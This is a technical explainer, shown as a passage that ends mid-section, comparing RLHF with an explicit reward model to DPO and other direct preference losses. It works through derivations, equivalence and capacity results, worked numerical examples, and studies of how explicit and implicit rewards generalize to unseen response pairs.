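# Explicit reward models and direct preference training: does skipping the reward model change what a language model generalizes to?

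## Two ways to train a language model on preferences

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. People, or sometimes another AI model, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce more responses of the preferred kind, in one of two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate network, the reward model, to give scores that match the recorded judgments, and then trains the language model to get high scores. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the judgments.

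The best known direct method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same objective that RLHF uses. They tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it did at least as well as RLHF at steering sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue, with a much simpler training process. They left open how a DPO-trained model would behave outside its training distribution, compared with a model trained against an explicit reward. Researchers have since studied that question, which is hard to answer largely because leaving out the reward model changes several things at once.

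### Demonstrations and comparisons

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Papers on preference training call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

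After pretraining alone, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, experts write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical review of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to copy. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers collect preference pairs.

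One such pair comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. The prompt was a request for the name of the South African president. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the reader should check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, but the record doesn't include the reason. GPT-4's answer was correct, and also longer and more cautious, so a system that learned to favor long answers would fit this pair as well as one that learned to favor correct ones. Thousands of pairs rule out some possible explanations for the preferences but not all, so two methods can fit the same data and still differ on new cases.

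Most of the methods turn comparisons into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, a fact that DPO depends on.

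The model also puts all responses to a prompt in a single order, but a group's combined preferences may not have one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three annotators who each rank three answers consistently. Two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Standard RLHF and DPO both rely on the assumption of a single order, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

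### RLHF step by step

Developers sample two responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and have annotators mark the better one. By convention, y_w is the preferred response (the winner) and y_l is the other (the loser).

The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number in place of next-token probabilities. Its training minimizes

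L_RM = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

where E is the average over the preference pairs. The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the annotator's actual choice, so a lower loss means a better account of the choices. If the score is a weighted sum of the network's internal features, Liu and colleagues note, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two responses. The score of an unfamiliar response then depends on which features it shares with the responses in the training pairs.

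With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and responses that the policy generates. The reference model π_ref is normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The KL divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses, and β controls how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. A small β permits large changes that increase reward. The objective includes the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

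This stage uses reinforcement learning because generating text means choosing discrete tokens, and ordinary gradient methods cannot differentiate through those choices. The standard algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round, the current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. Each response's score is the reward model's output minus the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score at each point in a response. A token's advantage is how much better the result was than this estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. To discourage large updates, the objective stops improving once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage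 favors.

According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), PPO keeps four models in memory (policy, reference model, reward model and value function), while DPO needs two. Newer algorithms such as RLOO and GRPO drop the value function and instead sample several responses to the same prompt, then compare each response's score with the others. For mathematics and programming, developers can also replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, as DeepSeek did in training its R1 reasoning model, but no such program exists for preferences about tone, helpfulness or safety.

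### Deriving DPO

DPO begins with the RLHF objective and asks which policy would maximize it exactly. For a single prompt and any reward r, a rearrangement gives

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

with

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_r. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

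That normalizing term is the obstacle. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and nobody can compute it. RLHF avoids it by searching for a good policy through reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt and is the same for both responses, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and subtracts out. What remains is

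r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

The last step puts this difference into the reward-model loss and writes the policy in training, π, in place of the ideal policy π_r. Call the right-hand side, with π in it, the margin m. The DPO loss is then

L_DPO = −E[ log σ(m) ]

The trained model and the reference model can both compute the probability of a given response, so the loss needs no sampling or reinforcement learning. The implicit reward is β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). A DPO-trained model can therefore also be used to score responses, and a response scores highly if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model.

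When β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other gives a margin of only 0.14 and a predicted preference of 53 percent. To predict 73 percent, training has to shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Spread evenly over a hundred tokens, that is only about 10 percent per token.

Each training step pushes up the log-probability of y_w and pushes down that of y_l, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate. The loss constrains only the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

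Once π replaces π_r, DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under assumptions about data and model capacity. Zeng and colleagues stress that the DPO loss no longer requires the policy to be the optimal one for some reward, so it allows solutions that RLHF rules out.

### The family of direct losses

DPO is one member of a family. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed that learning a reward from pairs is a binary classification problem, in which the margin predicts which response wins. Statisticians have many loss functions for classification, and each yields a direct method with the general loss E[ g(m) ], where g is a convex function that slopes downward at zero. Three choices of g give the methods that appear most often in comparisons with RLHF:

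| Method | g(m) | Loss at m = 0 | Loss at m = 1 | Loss at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand columns show how the methods differ. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the loss is lowest at an infinite margin, and only the end of training or the limits of the network keep the margin finite. SLiC has no further effect on a pair once the margin reaches 1. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) treats 1 as a target and penalizes overshooting it.

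Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and designed it to work without the Bradley-Terry assumption. Some papers write its target as 1, while *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses 1/2 and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses 1/(2τ). These are the same loss with the regularization constant on a different scale, so comparisons of β across papers need to account for the scale.

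The general form of SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) predates DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied it to human feedback in *SLiC-HF* and showed that it could learn from comparisons collected for a different model. The original version adds a supervised term to the hinge loss in the table.

None of the three losses contains the KL penalty of RLHF. The reference model and β enter only through the margin, which is computed only on responses in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes DPO's KL constraint as holding at the optimal solution but not during training. Tang and colleagues likewise found, by analysis and experiment, that regularization toward the reference model under an offline loss generally differs from the KL divergence that RLHF penalizes. Two runs with the same β can therefore end at quite different distances from the reference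 model, which makes it harder to compare RLHF with a direct method at equal β.

### Fresh responses and online DPO

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that the responses are fixed before training begins. As the policy changes, these responses become less like the ones it would generate. However, the DPO loss does not require fixed responses. In online DPO, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, the DPO loss updates the policy on that pair, and the cycle repeats. Iterative DPO does the same in larger batches, alternating between rounds of generation and labeling and rounds of training.

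Human annotators are too slow and costly for most such loops, so something else has to judge the responses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used another language model. Xiao and colleagues describe other options, including a policy that grades its own responses and an explicit reward model that labels them. When a reward model is the judge, online DPO no longer avoids reward modeling, even though its loss is the same.

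Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments on why iterative versions of DPO generally outperform offline ones, and identified a key factor as the explicit preference model that the iterative procedure uses. If that is right, some of the improvement that papers attribute to fresh responses comes from the preference model that judges them.

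### Four meanings of generalization

Part of the argument for skipping the reward model was about generalization. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed out that RLHF relies on two approximations: that scores can replace pairwise preferences, and that a reward model can generalize from the collected data to the unfamiliar responses a policy produces. DPO keeps the first approximation and avoids the second. But the policy it trains must still respond to unfamiliar prompts, so the policy has to generalize instead of the reward model. How well it does so depends on what one measures, and researchers use "generalization" to mean at least four things.

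- **Ranking unseen pairs.** Researchers take pairs that played no part in training and count how often the reward puts the preferred response first. They can run this test on an explicit reward model or on DPO's implicit reward, and neither has to write any text.
- **Probability on unseen responses.** The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, while a preference dataset contains only a few responses per prompt. The issue is how much probability training moves onto responses that appear nowhere in the data, including bad ones.
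- **Quality under further optimization.** Longer training, or a smaller β, can improve the training measure while the responses get worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, extended this idea to direct methods. Since these have no separate reward score to watch, they tracked how win rate changes with KL divergence from the reference model.
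- **Behavior on new prompts or tasks.** Here the finished model answers questions unlike those in its training data, for instance mathematics problems after training on general chat, and a judge or an answer key grades the result.

An implicit reward that ranks pairs accurately does not guarantee a policy that writes good answers. In experiments on summarization, Rafailov and colleagues compared how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs with how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Evidence that implicit rewards rank pairs poorly is therefore not enough to show that DPO-trained models write worse answers.

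### What changes when the reward model is skipped

A typical comparison sets PPO with a reward model against offline DPO. That changes how the reward is computed, where the training responses come from and what scores them. The online variants of DPO make it possible to change fewer of these at a time:

| Method | How the reward is computed | Where the responses come from | What scores the responses |
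|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | A separate network outputs a score | The current policy | The reward model |
| Offline DPO, IPO or SLiC | From the probabilities of the policy and the reference model | A stored dataset | Whoever labeled the dataset |
| Online DPO with a language-model judge | From the probabilities of the policy and the reference model | The current policy | Another language model |
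| Online DPO with a reward model as judge | From the probabilities of the policy and the reference model | The current policy | An explicit reward model |

Reviews often don't separate the effect of an explicit reward model from the effect of training on fresh responses. Xiao and colleagues rate RLHF "strong" and DPO "weak" on out-of-distribution generalization and attribute the gap to whether reward modeling is explicit or implicit, but the same comparison also lists RLHF as online and DPO as offline. Zeng and colleagues list two advantages of RLHF together, that the policy trains on its own responses and that the explicit reward model generalizes to responses nobody labeled. If fresh responses account for the gap, online DPO with any competent judge should close it. If the reward model's own generalization accounts for it, fresh responses will help only to the extent that their judge is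 reliable on unfamiliar text.

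## When the two methods should give the same model, and when limited capacity separates them

DPO substitutes the policy being trained for the ideal policy. Whether DPO and RLHF still have the same target model depends on what the policy and reward networks can represent. To study this, theorists assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so that each method finds the parameters with the lowest possible loss. Any remaining difference between the trained models then comes from the methods themselves.

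The results concern two sets of functions. The reward class contains every reward function the reward model can compute under some setting of its parameters. The policy class contains every policy the language model can become. Each policy has an implicit reward, so the policy class also defines a set of reward functions.

### The equivalence theorem

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that RLHF and DPO share a solution if the reward class and the policy class represent the same reward functions. The core of the argument is short. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with implicit rewards put into it. If both methods choose from the same candidates, the same loss on the same data selects the same reward, and that reward is the implicit reward of some policy π. RLHF then searches for the policy π′ that does best on this reward after the KL penalty.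 Because the reward equals β log( π / π_ref ), the objective simplifies to

E[ β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π′ ‖ π)

where the average is over responses from π′. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of zero when π′ = π, so reinforcement learning ends at the policy that DPO had already found.

Matching classes is a strong assumption, even when both networks start from the same language model. A reward model can output any number it computes from the whole text, while an implicit reward must be a sum of token log-probabilities, each normalized over the vocabulary, so two networks of the same design can represent different reward functions. Exact optimization is also a strong assumption, because RLHF solves two problems in a row and PPO may not reach the best policy in the second.

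When there is a reference model, Swamy and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains the policy with the lowest DPO loss of all possible policies. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by including the reference model in the definition of the matching classes, as the calculation above does.

The theorem applies to small datasets too. Swamy and colleagues found that the two methods have the same set of optimal solutions for any set of preference pairs. When the data leave many responses out, there can be many optimal solutions, and the theorem does not determine which one a training run will reach.

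### A proposed condition on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also depends on the quality of the reference model. They say it holds if and only if, for every pair in the data, the RLHF-optimal policy gives the human-preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The KL penalty can prevent this when the reference model strongly favors the rejected response.

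Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the other response 0.9, the true reward gap is 1, and β = 1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(1/β):

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = (0.1 / 0.9) · e = e/9 ≈ 0.30

The RLHF-optimal policy therefore gives the preferred response a probability of 23 percent and the dispreferred one 77 percent. Training made the preferred response more likely than before, but it is still less likely than the dispreferred one, which violates the proposed condition.

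DPO gives the same result. With a reward gap of 1, annotators choose y_w in 73 percent of comparisons and the other response in 27 percent. With unlimited data, the average DPO loss is therefore −0.73 log σ(m) − 0.27 log σ(−m), which is lowest at a margin of 1. With β = 1, that margin again means odds of e/9. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* gives one formula for the optimal odds under both methods, the reference model's odds times (α / (1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer y_w. The KL-regularized objective that both methods share keeps the dispreferred response more likely. Setting β below about 0.455 would make the preferred response more likely under both.

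The difference that Yang and colleagues derive comes from how they treat the labels. Their proof starts from the RLHF-optimal policy, raises the margin on a pair that violates the condition, and shows that the DPO loss falls. This step uses the loss −log σ(m), which assumes that y_w wins every comparison. It doesn't use the violated condition, so it would work equally well if the reference model gave each response a probability of 0.5. If y_w always wins, a flexible reward model would also push its reward gap toward infinity, as DPO does with its margin, and the RLHF policy would shift further toward y_w. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the substitution in DPO's derivation holds whichever response the optimal policy favors.

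So the proposed condition identifies a limit of the objective the two methods share, not a difference between them. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of pairs violated the condition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1. Length probably explains some of these violations, since annotators tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens.

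Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds a term to the RLHF objective that favors giving y_w a higher probability than y_l, and they derive a loss similar to DPO's from the modified objective. In one test they first damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20 percent of the data. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge, their method then reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.6 percent, against 17.2 percent for DPO. This is good evidence for changing the objective when the reference model is poor, but they didn't run RLHF from the same starting point, so the test doesn't show whether RLHF would have beaten DPO.

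### Four combinations of capacity

Limited capacity does separate the methods. Shi and colleagues analyzed the cases where the reward class, the policy class or both are misspecified. They judge each final policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty, which is the RLHF objective computed with the true reward.

| Can the reward class represent the true reward? | Can the policy class represent the best policy? | Result with unlimited data and exact optimization |
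|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | Equal if the classes match; otherwise either can win |

If only the policy class is limited, so that it can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF still learns the exact reward, and its second stage finds the best policy in that class. DPO chooses from the same class by a different criterion, so its policy can be as good as RLHF's but not better. If only the reward class is limited, so that it can't represent the true reward, DPO still recovers the optimal policy from the preferences, while RLHF optimizes an inaccurate reward.

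An example with one prompt and three possible responses shows how a strict gap arises in the case that favors RLHF. Responses A and B each have a true reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The policy has one adjustable number x, between −4 and 4, and its probabilities are proportional to

A: e^(x/2)  B: e^(−x/2)  C: 1

This policy can raise A above C only by lowering B below C by the same factor. The ideal policy would favor A and B equally and almost never produce C, but no value of x achieves that.

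RLHF uses the exact rewards, so it can find the policy in the class with the highest average reward minus the KL penalty. That policy has x = 4 and gives A 86.7 percent, B 1.6 percent and C 11.7 percent. It scores 9.9, compared with 8 for the reference model. Setting x to −4 scores the same, with A and B swapped. In both cases, one good response becomes rare in exchange for making the bad response much less likely.

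DPO fits the preferences pair by pair. Annotators almost always choose A over C, which pushes x up, and B over C, which pushes x down by the same amount. They split evenly between A and B, which holds x at zero. DPO therefore returns the reference model unchanged, and C keeps its one-third probability. Raising the rewards of A and B wouldn't change this, because the two pushes would still cancel.

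Online DPO does not solve this problem. As the policy produces A more often and B less often, comparisons between B and C become rare and push x down less. But annotators still split evenly between A and B. At x = 4, the implicit reward of A is 4 points above that of B, which predicts that annotators choose A 98 percent of the time. Correcting this error pulls x down more strongly than the comparisons of A with C push it up.

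Shi and colleagues proved that x returns to zero even under PILAF, a sampling scheme that brings the updates of online DPO close to those of RLHF. PILAF's approximation is good only when the implicit reward is close to the true one, and no policy in this class has such an implicit reward. Fresh samples change the weight of each pair but not what the policy can express. DPO requires the policy itself to be an accurate reward function, whereas in RLHF the policy only has to score well on a reward stored in another network.

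Moving the restriction from the policy to the reward model reverses the result. Suppose the policy is unrestricted, but the reward model has to give C the average of its scores for A and B. The reward model's best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimize and returns the reference model. DPO still reaches the ideal policy. Small reward models are common enough for this to matter. For example, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy. Shi and colleagues also suggest that a weak reward model helps explain why DPO beat PPO in one experiment in the original DPO paper, where the reward model started from GPT-2-large.

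### When both networks fall short

In real networks, both the reward model and the policy probably have limited capacity, and the theory predicts less about this case. If the two model classes match, RLHF and offline DPO give the same policy, but online DPO can beat both. Shi and colleagues show this with the one-number policy above and new rewards of 24 for A, 12 for B and 0 for C. The reward model now has the same limits as the policy. RLHF and offline DPO both settle near x = 1.5, because comparisons in which B beats C keep x low. Online DPO makes B rarer as it trains, so those comparisons lose their influence and x rises to 4. The average reward minus the KL penalty rises from about 15.6 to 20.3. Online DPO does better because it fits the implicit reward on responses from the current policy, while this version of RLHF fits its reward model once, on samples from the reference model.

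If the classes differ, which method does better can depend on luck. In one construction, RLHF does better with a reward that wrongly prefers one of two equally good responses, because the error happens to move probability away from a bad one. In another, a more flexible reward class makes RLHF learn a reward twice as large as the true one, and the policy moves too far from the reference model. Adding capacity to the reward model therefore does not always help when the policy is limited.

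Shi and colleagues expect a policy to be weaker than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while a DPO policy has to give each token the right probability, which depends on how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to write them. The policy's target is therefore usually more complicated than the reward alone.

They tested the predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they instead trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO did better. With both restrictions, RLHF did worse, and they attribute this to an especially weak reward model. The results match the theory, but RLHF used the true reward in the first test instead of one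 learned from preferences, so that test shows what RLHF can do with a perfect reward model, which practitioners never have.

### Error bounds for a limited reward model

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) earlier studied a reward model that cannot represent the true reward, in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. They assume the reward model is a weighted sum of features and the policy is log-linear (its probabilities are proportional to the exponential of such a sum). They also assume the best linear reward is within ε of the true reward for every response. They measure how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best possible policy, without subtracting a KL penalty.

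Their bound for RLHF contains a constant term, 2ε, that no amount of preference data removes. For DPO, the corresponding term is the smaller of 2ε and a multiple of β times a KL divergence that measures how far the policy class is from containing the optimal regularized policy. Developers can shrink this term by lowering β. But another part of DPO's error is proportional to 1/(βn), where n is the number of preference pairs, so a lower β requires more pairs to keep that part small. If β is set in proportion to 1/√n, both terms shrink as n grows.

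This agrees with the case in which Shi and colleagues find an advantage for DPO, because Nika and colleagues also assume that the policy class contains the optimal regularized policy. Their results are upper bounds on error, and a larger bound for RLHF allows a larger error but doesn't prove that one occurs. The three-response example is therefore stronger evidence that DPO can outperform RLHF.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches the opposite ranking. It derives an error at least proportional to γ for DPO and at most proportional to γ² for RLHF, where γ is the size of the misspecification. Ignoring constant factors, these bounds are 0.08 and about 0.006 when γ = 0.08. But the result assumes that the reward class can approximate the true reward to within a multiple of γ². If the reward model lacks enough capacity, both methods degrade by comparable amounts. The two papers disagree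 less than their conclusions suggest, because Nika and colleagues assume an adequate policy, while *The Deterministic Horizon* assumes an adequate reward model.

### How a limited policy can make DPO harmful

In the example with the tied responses, DPO fails because it leaves the policy unchanged from the reference model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can also make the policy worse than the reference model, again with unlimited data and exact optimization.

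They describe DPO as a projection. Among the implicit rewards the policy class can express, DPO selects the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true preferences, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. If the class contains the true reward, the weights don't matter, because one implicit reward fits every pair. If it doesn't, the policy has to fit some pairs at the expense of others, and the weights determine which pairs it fits better.

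Their example uses the same kind of one-number policy, with probabilities proportional to e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B and 1 for C. The true rewards are now 2, 3 and 1, so B is best. The reference model is uniform, and almost all comparisons in the data are between A and C. Annotators prefer A to C by a reward gap of 1, and DPO fits that gap by setting θ to about 1/β, which raises the probability of A but lowers that of B. With β = 10, the probability of B falls from 33.3 to 30.1 percent and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. This happens even though every label was consistent with the true reward and the reference model gave every response a reasonable probability.

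If almost all comparisons were between A and B, DPO would set θ to about −0.05 and the average reward would rise to 2.02. RLHF with an accurate reward model reaches about the same θ whatever the mix of pairs. The failure requires a lopsided dataset. With equal numbers of each pair, DPO would also move θ in the right direction, to about −0.043. But real preference data rarely cover all comparisons equally, and developers have no simple way to tell which pairs their policy will fit poorly in order to fit the rest.

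Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset during training. The loss can then fit parts of the true reward that the policy cannot express. If δ were unrestricted, it could fit all the preferences by itself and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore penalizes values of δ that would change the policy RLHF produces.

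In the example, a small RLHF update depends only on the difference between the rewards of A and B, so δ may take any values that are equal for those two. The true rewards (2, 3, 1) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which δ absorbs. With β = 10, the first part gives θ = −0.05, the RLHF solution. The fit is exact for all three pairs, so the result no longer depends on the mix of pairs. AuxDPO has no separate reward network, but δ provides part of what one would, because it stores reward information that the policy cannot express.

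The guarantee applies when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, whereas Yang and colleagues, for instance, used β = 0.1. Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4 percent to 27.1 percent with DPO and to 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6 percent and AuxDPO 52.0 percent. AuxDPO's advantage was larger when the training and test data came from different domains, which is consistent with its depending less on which pairs the data contain. But the comparison included only direct methods, so it doesn't establish that AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution in a full-sized language model.

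## How explicit and implicit rewards rank unfamiliar responses

The results on limited capacity assume unlimited data. When preference pairs are limited, an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward can rank the responses in every training pair the same way and still rank those in new pairs differently. To compare them, researchers train both from the same starting model on the same pairs and measure their accuracy on unseen pairs, where random guessing gets 50 percent.

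Accuracy at ranking unfamiliar responses matters most in RLHF and in versions of iterative DPO that label new responses with the implicit reward. It is a less reliable indicator of the quality of the text a DPO-trained model writes.

### Early accuracy tests

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward from three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), each time on one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (where GPT-4 judged the responses), Chatbot Arena (where users voted between two chatbots) and HH-RLHF (where people compared replies in conversations with an AI assistant). They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, including summaries and long answers to questions from Reddit.

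On held-out pairs from the training dataset, explicit and implicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of runs. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 percent of runs, by an average of 3 percentage points and at most 7. An implicit reward that was more accurate on the training dataset could still be less accurate on the others. When Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, for example, the implicit reward scored 75.3 percent on held-out HH-RLHF pairs and the explicit model 71.7 percent, but on the other datasets the implicit reward scored 66.3 percent and the explicit model 68.3 percent.

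Switching datasets changes both the prompts and the responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma-2B. To test new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same annotators judging both. To test new responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, generated new answers with versions of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4 compare them. The explicit model did better in both tests. Poor tuning of DPO is unlikely to explain the difference, because they tuned each method separately and chose one pass through the data for the explicit model and two for DPO.

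*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that implicit rewards rank responses less accurately than explicit ones because of how a single training step on one pair changes the scores of other responses. An earlier explanation was that a model with an implicit reward has to generate good responses as well as recognize them, and generating is often more difficult. The paper found that this cannot account for the gap in accuracy, because a DPO-trained model learned to recognize correct solutions to a graph puzzle without being able to produce any.

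### How one training step affects other responses

A language model turns the text it has read so far into a list of numbers, its hidden representation, written h. An explicit reward model reads the prompt and the whole response, then outputs a weighted sum of the numbers in h. To predict the next token, a language model uses a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary. It computes a weighted sum of h with each set to get a raw score for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The implicit reward is calculated from these probabilities.

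Razin and colleagues calculated what happens to the reward of some other response y′, to a prompt x′, after one small step of training on the pair (y_w, y_l). To keep the calculation manageable, they held the hidden representations fixed and let training change only the final weights. For an explicit reward model the change is

Δr(x′, y′) = ηg · ⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ⟩

Here η is the step size and g is the probability that the current scores give to the wrong ranking. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large and positive when two representations point in the same direction. The new response gains reward if its representation is more like y_w's than y_l's. Its wording affects the reward only through this representation. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred response will usually gain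 reward too.

For an implicit reward, the change is approximately

Δr(x′, y′) ≈ ηgβ² · [ S(y_w) − S(y_l) ]

S(v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ · ⟨ hidden representation before token i of y′, hidden representation before token j of v ⟩

The sum compares every position in the new response with every position in a training response v. Similar representations still matter, but each comparison has a coefficient ρ that depends on the tokens at the two positions:

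ρᵢⱼ = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p − q + overlap

Here p is the probability the model gives to the new response's token at the position in the training response, and q is the probability it gives to the training response's token at the position in the new response. The overlap term measures how similar the model's next-token predictions are at the two positions. If the two tokens are identical, ρ is positive and the update works much as it does for an explicit reward model. If they differ, ρ can be negative, and this is most likely when each token would have fitted well in the other's place, as synonyms often do.

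For example, suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the model can only answer "yes", "no", "sure" or "never". In the training pair, "yes" is the preferred answer and "no" is the rejected one. One step of DPO raises the raw score of "yes" by a small amount δ and lowers that of "no" by δ. It doesn't change the raw scores of "sure" and "never", but the four probabilities still have to add up to 1.

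| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | +0.6δ |
| sure | 0.3 | −0.4δ |
| no | 0.1 | −1.4δ |
| never | 0.1 | −0.4δ |

"Sure" loses probability although it means the same as the preferred answer. In the formula, ρ is −0.44 for "sure" against "yes" and −0.04 for "sure" against "no", which gives the difference of −0.4 in the table. "Never" falls by the same amount, so the step doesn't change how the implicit reward ranks "sure" against "never". An explicit reward model would learn from the same step that "sure" is better, if the network represents "sure" more like "yes" and "never" more like "no".

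### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved that this failure can last through the whole of training. They assumed that

- the hidden representations stay fixed,
- every response is a single token,
- both kinds of reward are able to rank all the training pairs correctly, and
- training uses gradient descent with a small enough step, starting from the reference model.

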